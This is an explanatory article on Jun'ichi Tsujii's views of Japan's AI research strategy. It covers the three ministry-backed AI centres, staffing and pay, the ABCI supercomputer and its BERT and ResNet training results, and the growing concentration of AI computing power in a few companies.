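# Jun'ichi Tsujii on Japan's national AI research strategy

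## Who is Jun'ichi Tsujii, and how did Japan organise its AI research?

Jun'ichi Tsujii (born 1949) is a Japanese computer scientist who works on natural language processing, especially machine translation and extracting knowledge from scientific texts. In 2015 he became director of the new Artificial Intelligence Research Center (AIRC) at the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), a public research institute under Japan's economy ministry. AIRC was the first of three national AI centres that Japan opened within two years, each under a different ministry. As director, Tsujii wrote slides for officials and essays for professional yearbooks, mostly in Japanese, in which he commented on how the country organised, staffed and equipped its AI research.

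Tsujii studied electrical engineering at Kyoto University, taught there, and in 1988 took a chair in computational linguistics in Manchester. He returned to Japan in 1995, became a professor at the University of Tokyo, and later spent four years at Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing. The Association for Computational Linguistics, the field's main learned society, made him its president in 2006. Six months into the AIRC job, Tsujii (2016) wrote in *研究の出口戦略* ("An exit strategy for research") that coming home from Beijing felt stranger than coming home from Britain had. AI research had changed enormously during his four years in Beijing, and Japan seemed to him strangely stagnant despite its noisy AI boom. He mainly blamed a lack of "exits", or routes from research to practical use. He thought the new centre's largest task was probably to build some in a country with few giant IT companies.

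He gave up the directorship between August 2021 and March 2024. A notice of 17 August 2021 on AIRC's *Information* page, about a lifetime achievement award from the same learned society, gives his title as director. The programme for the centre's March 2024 symposium, AIRC's *令和5年度 人工知能研究センター 国際シンポジウム*, lists Yasuhiro Katagiri as director. Tsujii's title of AIST Fellow does not help narrow the date, because he also held it while he was director. He signed his 2021 essay *Human-in-the-LoopのAI技術を目指して* ("Aiming at Human-in-the-Loop AI") with both titles. He signed his 2025 essay only as Fellow, since he no longer led the centre.

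### Three ministries, three centres and a council

Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, revived interest in AI in the 2010s, and three Japanese ministries each responded by setting up a research centre. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) set up the first, AIRC, in May 2015. The education and science ministry (MEXT) followed in April 2016 with the Center for Advanced Intelligence Project (AIP) at RIKEN, a large public research institute. The communications ministry (MIC) already had groups at its National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT) that had worked on machine translation, language processing and the brain since before the boom. In April 2017, NICT brought them together in a centre called AIS.

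On 12 April 2016, the month AIP opened, Prime Minister Shinzo Abe announced an AI Technology Strategy Council to coordinate this work. Anzai (2017), in *人工知能の未来戦略* ("A future strategy for AI"), quotes the announcement. Abe promised research goals and an industrial roadmap within the fiscal year, and said the council would be free of *tatewari*, the "vertical division" in which each Japanese ministry runs its own institutes and has little contact with the others. Yuichiro Anzai, an AI researcher who headed the country's main research-funding society, chaired the council. His slides list its four jobs: to write the goals and the roadmap, to act as a command post for AI research, to get the ministries to work together, and to support the research institutes while removing duplication.

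A chart from September 2016 in the same slides shows how the ministries were to split the work.

| Ministry | Institute and centre | Centre opened | The ministry's share of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| METI | AIST, AIRC | May 2015 | Applied research, standards, shared base technologies |
| MEXT | RIKEN, AIP | April 2016 | Basic research, training of researchers, large computers |
| MIC | NICT, AIS | April 2017 | Brain science for communications, speech translation, new networks |

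The ministries for agriculture, transport and health, which were supposed to use the results, appear below these three on the chart. Two working groups did much of the council's work. One aligned the research strategies of the three centres, and the other wrote the roadmap.

Tsujii did not sit on the council. Its nine founding members were two representatives of the business federation Keidanren, the presidents of two universities, and the heads of five public agencies, including AIST's president, Ryoji Chubachi. Tsujii is also missing from the member lists of two later bodies that advise the cabinet on AI. The first is the AI Strategy Council (*AI 戦略会議 構成員名簿*), which the government created in May 2023 after the arrival of ChatGPT, and the second is the expert panel on AI strategy (人工知能戦略専門調査会) that came afterwards. Yutaka Matsuo of the University of Tokyo chairs both. An organisation chart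 in Tsujii (2017), *AIRCの戦略とAIを取り巻く諸課題について* ("AIRC's strategy and the problems surrounding AI"), shows Matsuo as head of AIRC's planning team.

Tsujii's own role was closer to that of an expert witness. He presented those 2017 slides to a METI committee, attended a cabinet-level policy discussion in February 2018, and reported to the government's AI Steering Committee in April 2021. He came closest to steering policy at one ministry, MEXT. 科学技術・学術審議会's *情報科学技術分野における戦略的重要研究開発領域に関する検討会 名簿* (2024), a list from April 2024, names him as chair of a MEXT panel on which areas of information science deserve strategic priority. Its members included the head of RIKEN AIP and a laboratory director from NICT. So the national strategy he judged was written by other people, though his own centre depended on it.

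### The strategies of 2017 and 2019

The council delivered its AI Technology Strategy in March 2017, on time. It picked three priority fields: productivity; health, medical care and nursing; and mobility. Each had a three-phase roadmap to 2030 and beyond. The medical roadmap went from AI that supports doctors to AI that assists in every operation, and the transport roadmap from driver assistance to fully self-driving vehicles. The planners based the timings only on what they thought technically feasible, and warned that regulation could produce a quite different outcome. The strategy also included measures on research, shared data and tools, training, start-ups and public understanding of AI.

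This gave the three centres common targets and some common projects. By early 2018 they had begun joint work on automatic translation, medicine, nursing care and crowd movement, according to the minutes of the Council for Science, Technology and Innovation (2018), the cabinet's science policy body. The government had also started to pool translation data from across the country.

In the same minutes, the people in charge of the coordination bluntly criticise it, though none of them had an evident reason to run it down. Hiroto Izumi, an adviser to the prime minister, opened the meeting by reporting that Anzai had just told him the ministries still felt as divided as ever. Izumi added that Japan would never catch up with the United States and China if it set up a council for appearances, drew a roadmap and then let everyone go their own way. Anzai said that having a council did not by itself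 move anything forward. Kazuo Kyuma, the council's official adviser, thought each ministry was making progress but that the result was only "locally optimal". Tsujii attended the meeting, as did the heads of RIKEN AIP and NICT's brain research centre.

A second strategy replaced the first in June 2019. Ichikawa (2025), writing from outside government in *Norms in New Technological Domains*, says that the execution of the 2017 strategy "went somewhat astray due to inconsistent government frameworks", and that a new advisory body then produced a plan centred on people and research. AI Strategy 2019 set four objectives for Japan: to train and attract the people an AI era needs; to lead in applying AI to "real-world" industries such as medicine, farming and manufacturing; to develop technology for a sustainable and diverse society; and to build an international network for research and education.

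Its main effect on the three centres was to give them more partners. In December 2019 AIST, RIKEN and NICT founded the AI Japan R&D Network, a consortium of universities and public institutes, and in April 2023 they reorganised it to admit companies (MEXT, *AI R&D in Japan*). Tsujii (2021), in *これまでの研究成果と今後の方向性* ("Research results so far and future directions"), counted 115 Japanese institutions in the network. The three centres had been parallel projects of three ministries, and they became joint hosts of a national network. That is a real change, although the number of members is weak evidence of how much research they do together.

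The Government of Japan's *AI Strategy 2022* (2022) credits the government's 2019 plan with bringing AI and data science into schools and company training. But it concedes that in human resources, industrial competitiveness, a sustainable society and research and development the effects "have not yet been fully realized". The English is a tentative translation, made with the help of NICT's AI translator. The Japanese draft, 日本政府's *ＡＩ戦略 2022（素案）*, has a slightly different sense, saying that people had not yet been able to feel the effects sufficiently in any of these areas. The government allowed that some measures need time, and it did not grade the centres one by one. Surprisingly, though, it asked the core centres of the R&D network, whose division of labour went back to 2016, to make clear in which fields they meant to do the best research in the world.

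### Tsujii's account in 2017

Tsujii gave his most favourable picture of these arrangements in *変革期の人工知能* (2017), whose English title is "The Next Phase of Artificial Intelligence". He wrote it for the yearbook of Japio, Japan's patent information organisation, and signed it as director of AIRC, one of the three centres. The system he was describing had given AIRC money, staff and a mission. The article does not give his whole view, even for that year, because in March he had told METI's committee that Japan's organisational silos had changed little.

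In the essay he presents the three-ministry structure as a sensible sequence, with AIRC leading, RIKEN and NICT following, and the council linking them "organically". He lists the United States, Germany, Canada, Singapore, Britain, Taiwan and China as drawing up their own strategies, and says that Japan set out its research strategy and its vision of AI in society comparatively early. The dates support this claim. The Obama administration published an AI research plan in 2016, so Japan was not first, but Ichikawa also counts Japan among the early movers.

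He is more positive about the roadmap, which he thinks accurately captured how AI would spread through society. He argues that until recently a few huge IT companies had led the field by building one product for a mass market, and he expected the next stage to be more varied. A translation system for a hospital needs different vocabulary and data from one for a hotel or a patent office, and in medicine the data is held by hospitals, clinics, local governments and drug makers. Japan already had mature industries and services in the roadmap's fields, so he saw an opportunity for Japanese researchers there. His reasoning about the council's choice of fields is sound enough, though whether the opportunity was as large as he hoped is a separate question.

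Tsujii briefly describes the division of labour, saying that RIKEN AIP emphasises basic research and AIRC emphasises practical deployment. He thought AIRC had a large role in the national strategy because AI now had to merge with the technologies of other fields. He marks this as his own opinion, and as director of AIRC he would be expected to hold it. His split matches the council's chart, but in practice it was a difference of emphasis. AIRC's own plan had three layers, the bottom one being large-scale basic research, while RIKEN AIP's remit ran from the theory of deep learning to social problems, ethics and law.

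AIRC's growth is his main evidence that the arrangement was working. The centre had 77 people when it opened in May 2015 and 438 in September 2017, more than five times as many. He supplies the breakdown himself:

| Group | May 2015 | September 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Research staff | 33 | 98 |
| Researchers mainly from universities | 13 | 84 |
| Researchers mainly from industry | 0 | 32 |
| Postdoctoral researchers, technicians and assistants on contract | 18 | 106 |
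| Trainees, joint researchers and seconded staff | 10 | 112 |
| Administrators | 3 | 6 |
| Total | 77 | 438 |

AIST did not employ 173 of the 438 people, or about two in five. These were the group of 112, which included 60 students, and 61 of the 84 university researchers, who were visitors. Of the 98 research staff, 30 also held another post, which left a core of 68 researchers whose only post was at AIRC. The figure of 438 therefore greatly overstates the size of the laboratory. The total kept growing in the same way. *AI Collaborating with Humans in the Real World*, a talk Tsujii gave in early 2018, gives 461, and his *Real-world AI* (2019) gives 563, of whom 80 were research staff and another 35 held concurrent posts.

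This was all done openly, and some of it was deliberate. Tsujii held that applying AI requires people from many disciplines to work together, and no institute could hire them all outright. He had also told METI's committee in March 2017 that AI researchers were scarce worldwide, so AIRC would have to get more out of the people available, starting with cooperation among the three centres. Borrowing researchers is a reasonable response to that shortage, but the headline number is weaker evidence of national capacity than it appears, because many of the same people also counted towards the strength of a university or a company.

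The essay gives one concrete example of cooperation across ministries, the sharing of a computer. Tsujii explains that a good graduate student can write a neural translation model alone, but that choosing its hyperparameters, the settings fixed before training begins, is hard. Researchers have to build a huge number of versions of the model and compare how well they translate, so the group with the most computing power has a large advantage. In April 2017 AIST had started up a machine for this kind of work, the AIST AI Cloud (AAIC), and NICT's translation group was using it to tune its models. MIC's researchers were thus running their experiments on METI's hardware, although the council's chart had put large computers under MEXT. This sharing was useful and crossed the boundary that Abe had complained of, but it did not require agreement about who should research what, which was the harder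 part of the council's job. AIST planned to open a much larger machine, ABCI, to the whole Japanese research community from 2018.

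## What did he think held Japan back in people and institutions?

Tsujii made his sharpest criticism of Japanese research in March 2017, when he spoke to a METI advisory committee on industrial policy. The committee's minutes show that he had something to gain, because Abe wanted at least five world-class centres where universities and companies would do research together, and the METI official who opened the discussion called Tsujii's institute, AIRC, a candidate. But Tsujii criticised AIRC too. In his slides he made five complaints, mostly phrased as questions, starting with whether Japan could go on as it was.

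### Too few people move

Tsujii thought Japan could not supply the AI researchers it needed, because Japanese researchers rarely change employer or country. He told the committee that China recruits from a billion people, the United States from the whole world, and Europe from outside as well as from its own population of more than 300 million. Japan had limited itself to 100 million people, which he considered too few. The comparison is loose, since Germany has fewer people than Japan, but a German institute can hire across the European Union without arranging visas, and Japan belongs to no such bloc.

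He blamed excessive egalitarianism and the habit of doing what everyone else does, which he thought were worst in large organisations. In his talk he included AIST among the bodies whose inertia kept people where they were. He also thought Japan trailed Germany and the Nordic countries in building social consensus, so it could not rely on a fluid labour market or on broad agreement about what to change. He proposed a national strategy for social change, but this is the vaguest of his five points, and he said little about what the strategy would contain apart from a steadier flow of people from abroad.

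When Tsujii came home from Beijing, the attitudes of young Japanese researchers baffled him. In his January 2016 column he wrote that they avoided fixed-term posts for fear of having no job afterwards, and chose universities over companies for the same reason. He contrasted them with a researcher who took a doctorate in eastern Europe in 2012, published influential work on word meaning from a large IT company in 2013, and joined a rival in 2014. After six months, he blamed the Japanese attitude mainly on the lack of places to move on to, not on the young researchers themselves.

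### Cooperation stops at the laboratory

His second complaint was about the "vertical" structure of Japanese institutions. Abe had promised that a council would end the ministries' silos, and that council was then eleven months old. Tsujii saw signs that organisations were becoming less keen to do everything themselves, but no great change in the structure. Individual researchers from different institutions worked together, but their superiors seldom joined in, especially in public bodies. Some people were trying to change this, but existing rules prevented them. As a result, Japan rarely formed the large groups that take on big problems in Europe and the United States.

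He asked whether the country had strategists who could plan such work and organisers who could run it, or whether it would all end in slogans. His remedy was to collaborate across institutions and borders wherever possible, since even American universities were losing their AI staff to a few companies. This is good advice for a research director, but it leaves open who should do the organising. The senior officials and advisers who complained about the ministries in February 2018 described much the same problem, and they had more power to fix it than he did.

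### Waiting for good people to apply

Tsujii said famous universities and national institutes still assumed that good people would apply if they waited. He wanted them to recruit aggressively, with bold salaries and quick decisions, because there was now a world market for AI researchers and Japan still paid everyone alike.

He thought Japan treated foreign researchers like baseball stars hired from the American major leagues for a season, with no plan for keeping them. Those who stayed met a very low glass ceiling, because Japanese organisations gave foreign managers little chance to work effectively. He noted that Microsoft, his former employer, had an Indian chief executive and a Chinese chief technology officer, though he suspected there was a glass ceiling even there.

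Tsujii also objected that Japan judged researchers by their papers. Putting AI into a hospital or factory requires working closely with the people there, and publication counts barely reflect that work. He wanted institutions to value social impact as well. In February 2018 he told the Council for Science, Technology and Innovation that the number of papers was an indicator of the past. The big American companies had published a great deal because they employed many researchers, he argued, but that did not show who would produce the next technology. He thought universities that made paper counts a goal were encouraging a "follower mentality".

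In the same speech he conceded that his campaign for practical applications had gone a little too far. A centre of AIRC's size could not serve every hospital and factory that wanted help. It had to develop core techniques that many users could share, and bring those users' problems back into research. This is an important correction to the 2017 slides, because an institute that rewarded only social impact would soon have its best people working as consultants.

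### Trial sites and shared data

Tsujii's fourth point was that Japan should experiment more. He pointed to northern England and the Nordic countries, where many parties had set up trials to improve people's health, and he mentioned the English programme, Connected Health Cities, by name. He proposed special zones in Japan where researchers could work with data holders and a system's future users. He also wanted the zones to attract young foreigners, and suggested allowing short stays at an international residence near AIRC's Tokyo site.

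AIST made some progress towards this. Tsujii reported that by 2019 it had opened a building with a mock factory, a robotic biology laboratory and a mock convenience store. Such a building lets engineers test robots and collect data, but it does not bring in patients, local governments or hospitals, and involving them was the harder part of his proposal.

Fifth, he argued that some tasks need the state to lead. His main example was health data, which no single company could assemble. AIRC had begun working with the National Cancer Center and the start-up Preferred Networks, and he hoped this would lead to a national platform comparable to the European Bioinformatics Institute, which stores and shares biological data. He wanted the state to decide where companies should compete and where they should cooperate, instead of leaving individual researchers to choose the shared problems.

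Industry partly agreed. At the 2018 meeting Toru Nishikawa, the president of Preferred Networks, asked the state to organise shared safety data for self-driving cars and robots. Toshio Yanagida, who headed NICT's brain research centre, then said that companies supported sharing in principle but would not hand over data they had spent hundreds of millions of yen collecting. According to Yanagida, they trusted no existing body to manage it, and he proposed setting up a trusted one at his own centre. Tsujii's case for state leadership is strongest here, since the companies wanted an arrangement that none of them could set up alone.

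### What came of AIST's hiring plans?

Tsujii described three measures to the committee in 2017. In October 2016 the government had given AIST a special status for leading national institutes, and AIST had since arranged to offer salaries of up to 50 million yen a year. It was also negotiating joint appointments with universities and start-ups. These would let an AIRC researcher earn a high salary at a start-up while helping it use the centre's technology, or let a start-up's researcher do basic research at AIRC. Finally, AIST was preparing to bring in European academics and build an internationally open team around them.

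It is unclear whether AIST ever paid anyone 50 million yen. Judging by recent pay figures, such a salary would be far outside normal practice. AIST keeps its president's monthly pay within the grade of an administrative vice-minister, the top career official in a ministry, according to its pay disclosure for fiscal 2025. The National Institute for Materials Science (NIMS) publishes what its researchers can expect to earn. It does not specialise in AI, but it has the same special status as AIST and recruits under similar public-sector constraints.

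| Position | Approximate annual pay, million yen |
|---|---|
| AIST's maximum offer to a researcher, 2017 | 50 |
| Administrative vice-minister, in AIST's fiscal 2025 disclosure | 25.2 |
| NIMS researcher ten years after a doctorate, fiscal 2025 | 8.45 |
| NIMS researcher five years after a doctorate, fiscal 2025 | 7.18 |
| NIMS researcher just after a doctorate, fiscal 2025 | 6.78 |

A researcher on the maximum salary would earn about twice as much as a vice-minister and seven times as much as a new colleague at NIMS. Ordinary pay rises by only a quarter in the first ten years, so the flat scale Tsujii complained of remains. An institute could make an exception for one or two stars, but it would be hard to staff a whole laboratory that way.

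Joint appointments grew slowly. According to Tsujii's 2017 essay, AIRC had none when it opened and five in September of that year. He counted those five in a group of researchers drawn mainly from universities. Only four members of the group came from industry, so at most four of the joint appointments can have involved companies, including start-ups. AIRC employed more than six times as many researchers from NEC and other companies under a different arrangement.

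The European plan is harder to trace. AIRC had 20 foreigners among its research staff in both September 2017 and March 2018, and Tsujii put the number in the whole centre at about 70 on the later date. The 20 researchers made up nearly a third of the 67 full research staff, a high share for a Japanese public institute. But the centre's organisation chart for April 2018 has no team described as international, so if the European academics came, they probably joined existing teams. In a brochure for the centre that includes Tsujii's profile, AIST still wanted to "actively increase the number of foreign researchers".

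Over a longer period, from 2016 to 2023, NIMS hired 111 researchers, 22 of them from abroad. The share from abroad was one in five in both halves of the period, so recruitment was open to foreigners but did not become more so. NIMS's experience also fits Tsujii's warning about waiting for applicants. Between 2019 and 2023 it ran 56 advertisements for posts in specified fields, including repeats after it had found nobody suitable, and 42 of them drew five applicants or fewer. When it left the field open, it received 63 applications on average.

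In a 2019 essay, Tsujii described how large American companies had drawn in AI researchers. The companies collected data from users of their services and built enormous data centres to handle it. Research on computing at that scale then moved out of the universities, and the researchers followed. The companies used their profits to hire AI specialists at high salaries, and the resulting improvements in technology brought in more profit and more data. On this account, a Japanese institute that matched the salaries would still have lacked the data and the machines. By May 2018 Tsujii was therefore calling for employers in manufacturing, medicine, farming and services that could be as attractive to researchers as Google. He wanted public institutes to offer researchers a sizeable and lasting group to work in.

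### The case for stable jobs and steady funding

AIST's largest hiring reform since then has moved towards job security. In April 2022 it abolished the fixed-term posts through which young researchers had worked towards tenure, and greatly expanded permanent hiring, according to its 2023 recruitment notice. It planned to hire about 150 permanent researchers in the round covered by that notice. AIRC was among the units offering tenured posts from April 2026.

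The change goes against the emphasis of Tsujii's 2017 slides, but it fits what he had observed in 2016. If good young researchers avoid fixed-term jobs, an institute that cannot match Google's pay can compete by offering permanent ones. RIKEN AIP has kept fixed-term contracts for at least some of its posts. Its May 2026 advertisement offers one-year contracts, renewable up to about seven years, or five for a postdoctoral researcher.

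AIST has also tried to increase the supply of researchers. Masashi Sugiyama, the director of RIKEN AIP, estimated at a 2018 meeting that only 10 to 20 per cent of master's students at the main AI universities went on to a doctorate. Officials at the same meeting cited a forecast that Japan would be short of about 47,000 AI specialists by 2020. Since fiscal 2024, AIST has let researchers it hires with a master's degree earn a doctorate as part of the job, which makes the degree less risky for them. Previously they had to do it in their own time. In early 2026 AIST was recruiting a new group on these terms.

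Tsujii defended steady funding at the same 2017 meeting where he called for a freer market in researchers. Several business leaders on the committee wanted major changes at the universities. Tomoko Namba, the founder of the internet company DeNA, proposed dividing much of the state's block grant, the universities' basic funding, according to how much outside money each one raised. Tsujii replied that large cuts to the grant were a poor strategy. He said they had exhausted regional universities and removed posts for young people, who became more inward-looking and more desperate for tenure. Yasuo Kitaoka of Osaka University had just told the committee that the cuts also left researchers less time for research.

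Tsujii's alternative was to change how universities spend money and reward staff. He thought they could pool the overhead payments they receive from projects and use them to keep employing researchers after a project ended. He knew a professor at Carnegie Mellon University who had spent a whole career on this "soft money". In Japan, a researcher's job usually ended with the project. Professors who won large grants got the same pay, teaching load and space as those who won none, and often ended up busier and out of pocket. He argued that introducing competition for funds without changing this would only exhaust the universities. This is his most persuasive argument on the subject because it explains why a reform he might have been expected to welcome could fail.

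Junichi Hasegawa of Preferred Networks gave the committee a more cheerful account. More than 20 per cent of his company's staff were foreign, and Europeans kept arriving after it did well in a robotics contest in Germany. He thought Japanese recruits were often better than foreign ones, and that students lacked only hard practical problems to work on. The following year Nishikawa reported that internships for people overseas had drawn about 140 applications in two weeks. The company was a fashionable start-up and not a typical employer, but its experience shows that foreigners' unwillingness to come did not fully explain Japan's isolation.

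Sugiyama's experience helps to reconcile the two accounts. RIKEN AIP also had plenty of young foreigners applying for internships, but senior researchers turned down the posts it offered them. He blamed slow visas and the lack of support for families, which a research centre could not fix by itself. That supports Tsujii's complaint that Japan had trouble attracting and keeping senior foreigners, though it suggests that some of them decided against coming before a glass ceiling could affect their careers there.

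Kenji Kushida of Stanford University disagreed with Tsujii about which people Japan needed. In a 2020 paper for the Japanese think tank NIRA, he argued that the country was most short of managers and employees who could use AI tools well, and had less need of people who could build the best ones. He wanted companies and universities to teach these users to identify problems worth solving. Tsujii had moved some way towards this view by May 2018, when he told officials that the usual division into researchers, engineers and users no longer fitted and asked for people who could find problems and create businesses. But he was running a laboratory and still needed researchers who could build the technology.

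## How did he think Japan could answer the concentration of data, computing power and talent?

Hiring was one part of a wider problem that Tsujii described in his 2019 essay, *日本の人工知能* ("AI in Japan"). He wrote that AI research depends on data, computing power and algorithms, and by algorithms he meant the people who develop them. A few American companies were gathering all three, and each gain made the next one easier. He thought this concentration was bad for the future of AI research, and that the key question for Japan was how to respond.

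Tsujii objected partly because AI was spreading into medicine, nursing care and transport, and he did not want a handful of private companies to own the underlying technology. He also feared for manufacturers, whose competitiveness would increasingly depend on AI. He noted that universities and public institutes in Europe and the United States had similar worries.

In his 2017 essay, Tsujii wrote that the big companies' hold on AI was quickly crumbling as firms with their own data and technology entered the field, but two years later he wrote that it had tightened since AIRC opened in 2015. He still expected it to loosen, because governments were building large computers for outside researchers and AI was moving into industries whose data the internet companies did not own.

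### A public computer for AI

AIST's own computing power grew very fast. The table shows peak speeds in petaflops (one petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second) at half precision, a coarse arithmetic that works well for neural networks.

| Machine | In use from | Peak speed, petaflops |
|---|---|---|
| Nairobi | 2016 | 0.5 |
| AAIC | 2017 | 8.6 |
| ABCI | 2018 | 550 |
| ABCI 2.0, an extension of ABCI | 2021 | 300 more |
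| ABCI 3.0 | 2024 | 6,220 |

In 2017 Tsujii had promised "more than 130" petaflops for ABCI, and AIST delivered four times that. The figures from ABCI onwards come from *ABCI 3.0* (2024), by the machine's engineers Takano, Takizawa and colleagues. The original ABCI had 4,352 GPUs, the graphics chips on which most neural networks train, though the number appears once as 4,532 in Tsujii's essay.

His main example of a use for such a machine was BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Google trained it once on a large amount of ordinary text to produce a general "pre-trained" model. Other researchers then fine-tune it by training it a little further on a small set of examples for one task, such as finding gene names in a paper. Experts have to label those examples by hand, which Tsujii considered the biggest obstacle to using such systems in practice. BERT reduced the number of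 examples needed. By 2019, fine-tuned versions held the best scores on the standard tests in his field.

Many groups could fine-tune BERT, although the larger of its two versions was too much for an average university laboratory. Building a new BERT was far harder, but anyone who wanted a Japanese one had to do it, because Google had trained its model on 3.3 billion words of English. Tsujii estimated that this would take a well-equipped laboratory with 16 GPUs about ten days. That is tolerable for one model, but to study how such models behave, researchers must build many of them with different texts and settings, which only a handful of institutions in the world could do. At ten days each, a laboratory could build only 36 a year, and Tsujii thought renting Google's chips cost too much for this kind of work.

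He then compared training times for the larger BERT. Google used TPUs, its own AI chips. Tsujii counted each TPU as four GPUs, which makes the first three rows below comparable.

| Hardware | Training time |
|---|---|
| 16 Google TPUs | 4 days |
| 64 ABCI GPUs, with TensorFlow software | 4.06 days |
| 64 ABCI GPUs, with PyTorch software at half precision | 2.35 days |
| 4,096 ABCI GPUs, if the 2.35-day job divided perfectly | 53 minutes |
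| 4,096 ABCI GPUs, Tsujii's estimate | 18.4 minutes |

The fourth row is calculated from the 64-GPU time of 2.35 days, or 3,384 minutes. With 64 times as many GPUs, the job would take about 53 minutes at best. Tsujii's figure of 18.4 minutes is almost three times faster. His chart labels it an extrapolation from a timing on 16 GPUs and adds that the model can train with large batches. A batch is the set of examples that the chips process before they pool their results, so larger batches mean fewer interruptions, which may explain part of the difference. But if training time falls in proportion to the number of GPUs, 18.4 minutes on 4,096 GPUs corresponds to 3.3 days on 16, while the 64-GPU time corresponds to more than nine. In the body of the essay, he states this optimistic projection without the caveat, writing that ABCI can train BERT in under 20 minutes.

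Large clusters also lose time to communication. Mikami, Suganuma and colleagues at Sony (2018) trained an image model on ABCI and report in *Massively Distributed SGD* that 1,024 GPUs worked at 85 per cent of their ideal combined speed, and 4,096 GPUs at 73 per cent. If BERT's training had lost a similar share of speed, it would have taken a little over an hour.

Tsujii's argument still holds after the correction, since an hour would have been a great improvement on ten days. The more important limit is that a run on 4,096 GPUs takes up 94 per cent of ABCI, a machine meant for the whole country. At the 64-GPU rate, ABCI could have trained about 29 large BERTs a day if it had done nothing else. That was plenty for research on models of BERT's size, provided the models did not grow much.

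### What researchers did with it

AIRC used ABCI to train a BERT from scratch on 18 billion words of biomedical papers. Tsujii reports that it was much better than Google's original at recognising the names of things in a collection of texts on cancer genetics, and that a larger version did better still. The new model was trained on more than five times as much text as Google's, and on text about the right subject, so the comparison doesn't show how much each difference contributed. The result covers only one task, but it supports his view that one general BERT would not be enough and that researchers would want pre-trained models for particular fields.

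A medical imaging project extended the idea, using the large computer to make up for a shortage of data, as Tsujii had hoped. Few labelled images of bladder tumours exist, because doctors have to examine each one. The researchers took a model trained on everyday photographs and trained it to spot signs of a stomach bacterium, for which labelled images were easy to produce in quantity. They then trained it on bladder images. According to Tsujii's later slides, this method raised the share of lesions detected from 86.2 to 92.0 per cent.

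His other example was a race to train ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition model, on ImageNet's 1.28 million photographs. Microsoft had needed 29 hours in 2015. By 2018 the Chinese company Tencent had reached 6.6 minutes, and in November of that year a Sony team using 2,176 of ABCI's GPUs took 224 seconds. Tsujii described the system as joint work by Sony and AIST. Everyone named as an author on the Sony paper works for Sony, and they thank AIST for computing time, which it had awarded under a competitive scheme. This supports his argument better than joint work would, since a public machine is meant for other people to use.

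Sony soon cut its time to 122 seconds with 3,456 GPUs. In March 2019 a Fujitsu group reached 74.7 seconds with only 2,048 (Yamazaki, Kasagi and colleagues, 2019, *Yet Another Accelerated SGD*), so better software had mattered more than extra chips. Google had taken 1.8 minutes on its own hardware. Tsujii's claim that ABCI let Japan compete on equal terms was therefore fair for this benchmark. But the benchmark measured how fast engineers could train a model that Microsoft had designed three years earlier, so a country could win without inventing a better model.

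### Real-world AI

A public computer could not give Japanese researchers Google's data. Tsujii's answer was what he called real-world AI, which works in factories, hospitals, transport and care instead of only on internet data. He argued that internet companies could not collect the data for medicine and manufacturing through their own services, because hospitals and factories hold it. He also argued that the companies' monopoly on data would dissolve "naturally" as AI spread.

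He reasoned the same way about people. AI specialists cannot develop a cancer drug without biologists and doctors, whom the internet companies had not hired in large numbers. Likewise, manufacturing engineers had done most of the work on "digital twins", the computer simulations companies use to design and test products. Japan was short of AI researchers but had many experienced engineers, doctors and care workers.

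In 2017 he used machine translation as an example. Google already offered more than 100 languages. Translating between 100 languages takes 9,900 models if each direction between each pair has its own, plus the specialised versions he expected users to want. A company serving a mass market would struggle to maintain so many, and he thought this gave NICT and Japanese start-ups room to compete.

By the early 2020s he was presenting this as a national strategy. The slides already mentioned, which date from after November 2021, say that Japan should set its AI apart from American and Chinese AI. They list manufacturing, medicine, drug discovery, robots and scientific research as fields where Japan has good data and experts. They also list problems that Japan faces early, such as an ageing population, worn-out infrastructure and natural disasters, and describe these as a large future market. Other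 countries will face some of these problems later, but facing them first does not guarantee that Japan will be the first to sell solutions.

His best evidence is a project with Nagasaki University on diagnosing lung disease from tissue images. The system showed pathologists the visual features it was relying on, they sorted these using their medical knowledge, and the system then learned from the result. Its score rose from 0.65 to 0.90, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The doctors' expertise clearly added something here that more computing alone might not have. AIST, NEC and two partners also reported that a system combining AI with simulation cut by 40 per cent the time a chemical plant needed to settle after a change of operation.

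The argument has two problems. First, Google does not have the data scattered among hospitals and factories, but no one else has it all either. Tsujii recognized this in his foreword to a 2017 AIST brochure, where he wrote that only a public body could connect the data that companies and universities were unable to open up. Even so, Japanese companies remained reluctant to hand theirs over. Second, nothing stopped an American company from signing its own agreement with a hospital.

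The other problem is that if a specialised system starts from a general pre-trained model, as in Tsujii's own account of BERT, whoever can afford to build the best general model has an advantage in every field that uses one. He expected public computers to let others build general models too, so his case for real-world AI depended partly on that forecast.

### Did the concentration ease?

That forecast failed, although Tsujii was right that governments would build more AI computers. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) reports that the speed of the leading public machines grew 1.9-fold a year between 2019 and 2025, while that of the leading company machines grew 2.7-fold. Over six years, that difference compounds to a factor of eight. Companies' share of the AI supercomputing in the paper's dataset rose from 40 to 80 per cent.

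The dataset covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's capacity, but the research group Epoch AI, which tracks AI chips by owner, found a similar trend. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 63 per cent of the world's AI computing power in early 2024 and 71 per cent at the end of 2025.

ABCI grew but fell further behind the most powerful AI supercomputer. At the start of 2019 the leader was Summit, at an American national laboratory, with 27,648 Nvidia V100 chips. ABCI had 16 per cent as many of the same chip. In March 2025 the leader was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 H100 and H200 chips. ABCI 3.0 has 6,128 H200s, about 3 per cent as many. The OECD's entry on *AI Bridging Cloud Infrastructure 3.0 (ABCI 3.0)* (2026) still listed 6,128 chips in July 2026.

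The gap is wider if one counts all the computing a company uses, not just its largest machine. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for the end of 2025 in "H100-equivalents", a common unit based on chips' peak speed. ABCI 3.0 uses H200s, which are as fast as H100s, so it counts as about 6,100.

| User | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | Multiple of ABCI 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
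| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 284 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 258 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 194 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 163 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 100 |

The estimates are uncertain, and these companies also use their chips to serve customers. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI split its computing about equally between research and customers in 2025, which would leave it roughly 140 times ABCI's capacity for research. AIST has a second machine, ABCI-Q, for work that combines AI with quantum computing, but by AIST's figure of 2.1 exaflops (2,100 petaflops), it would add only about a third to ABCI's capacity.

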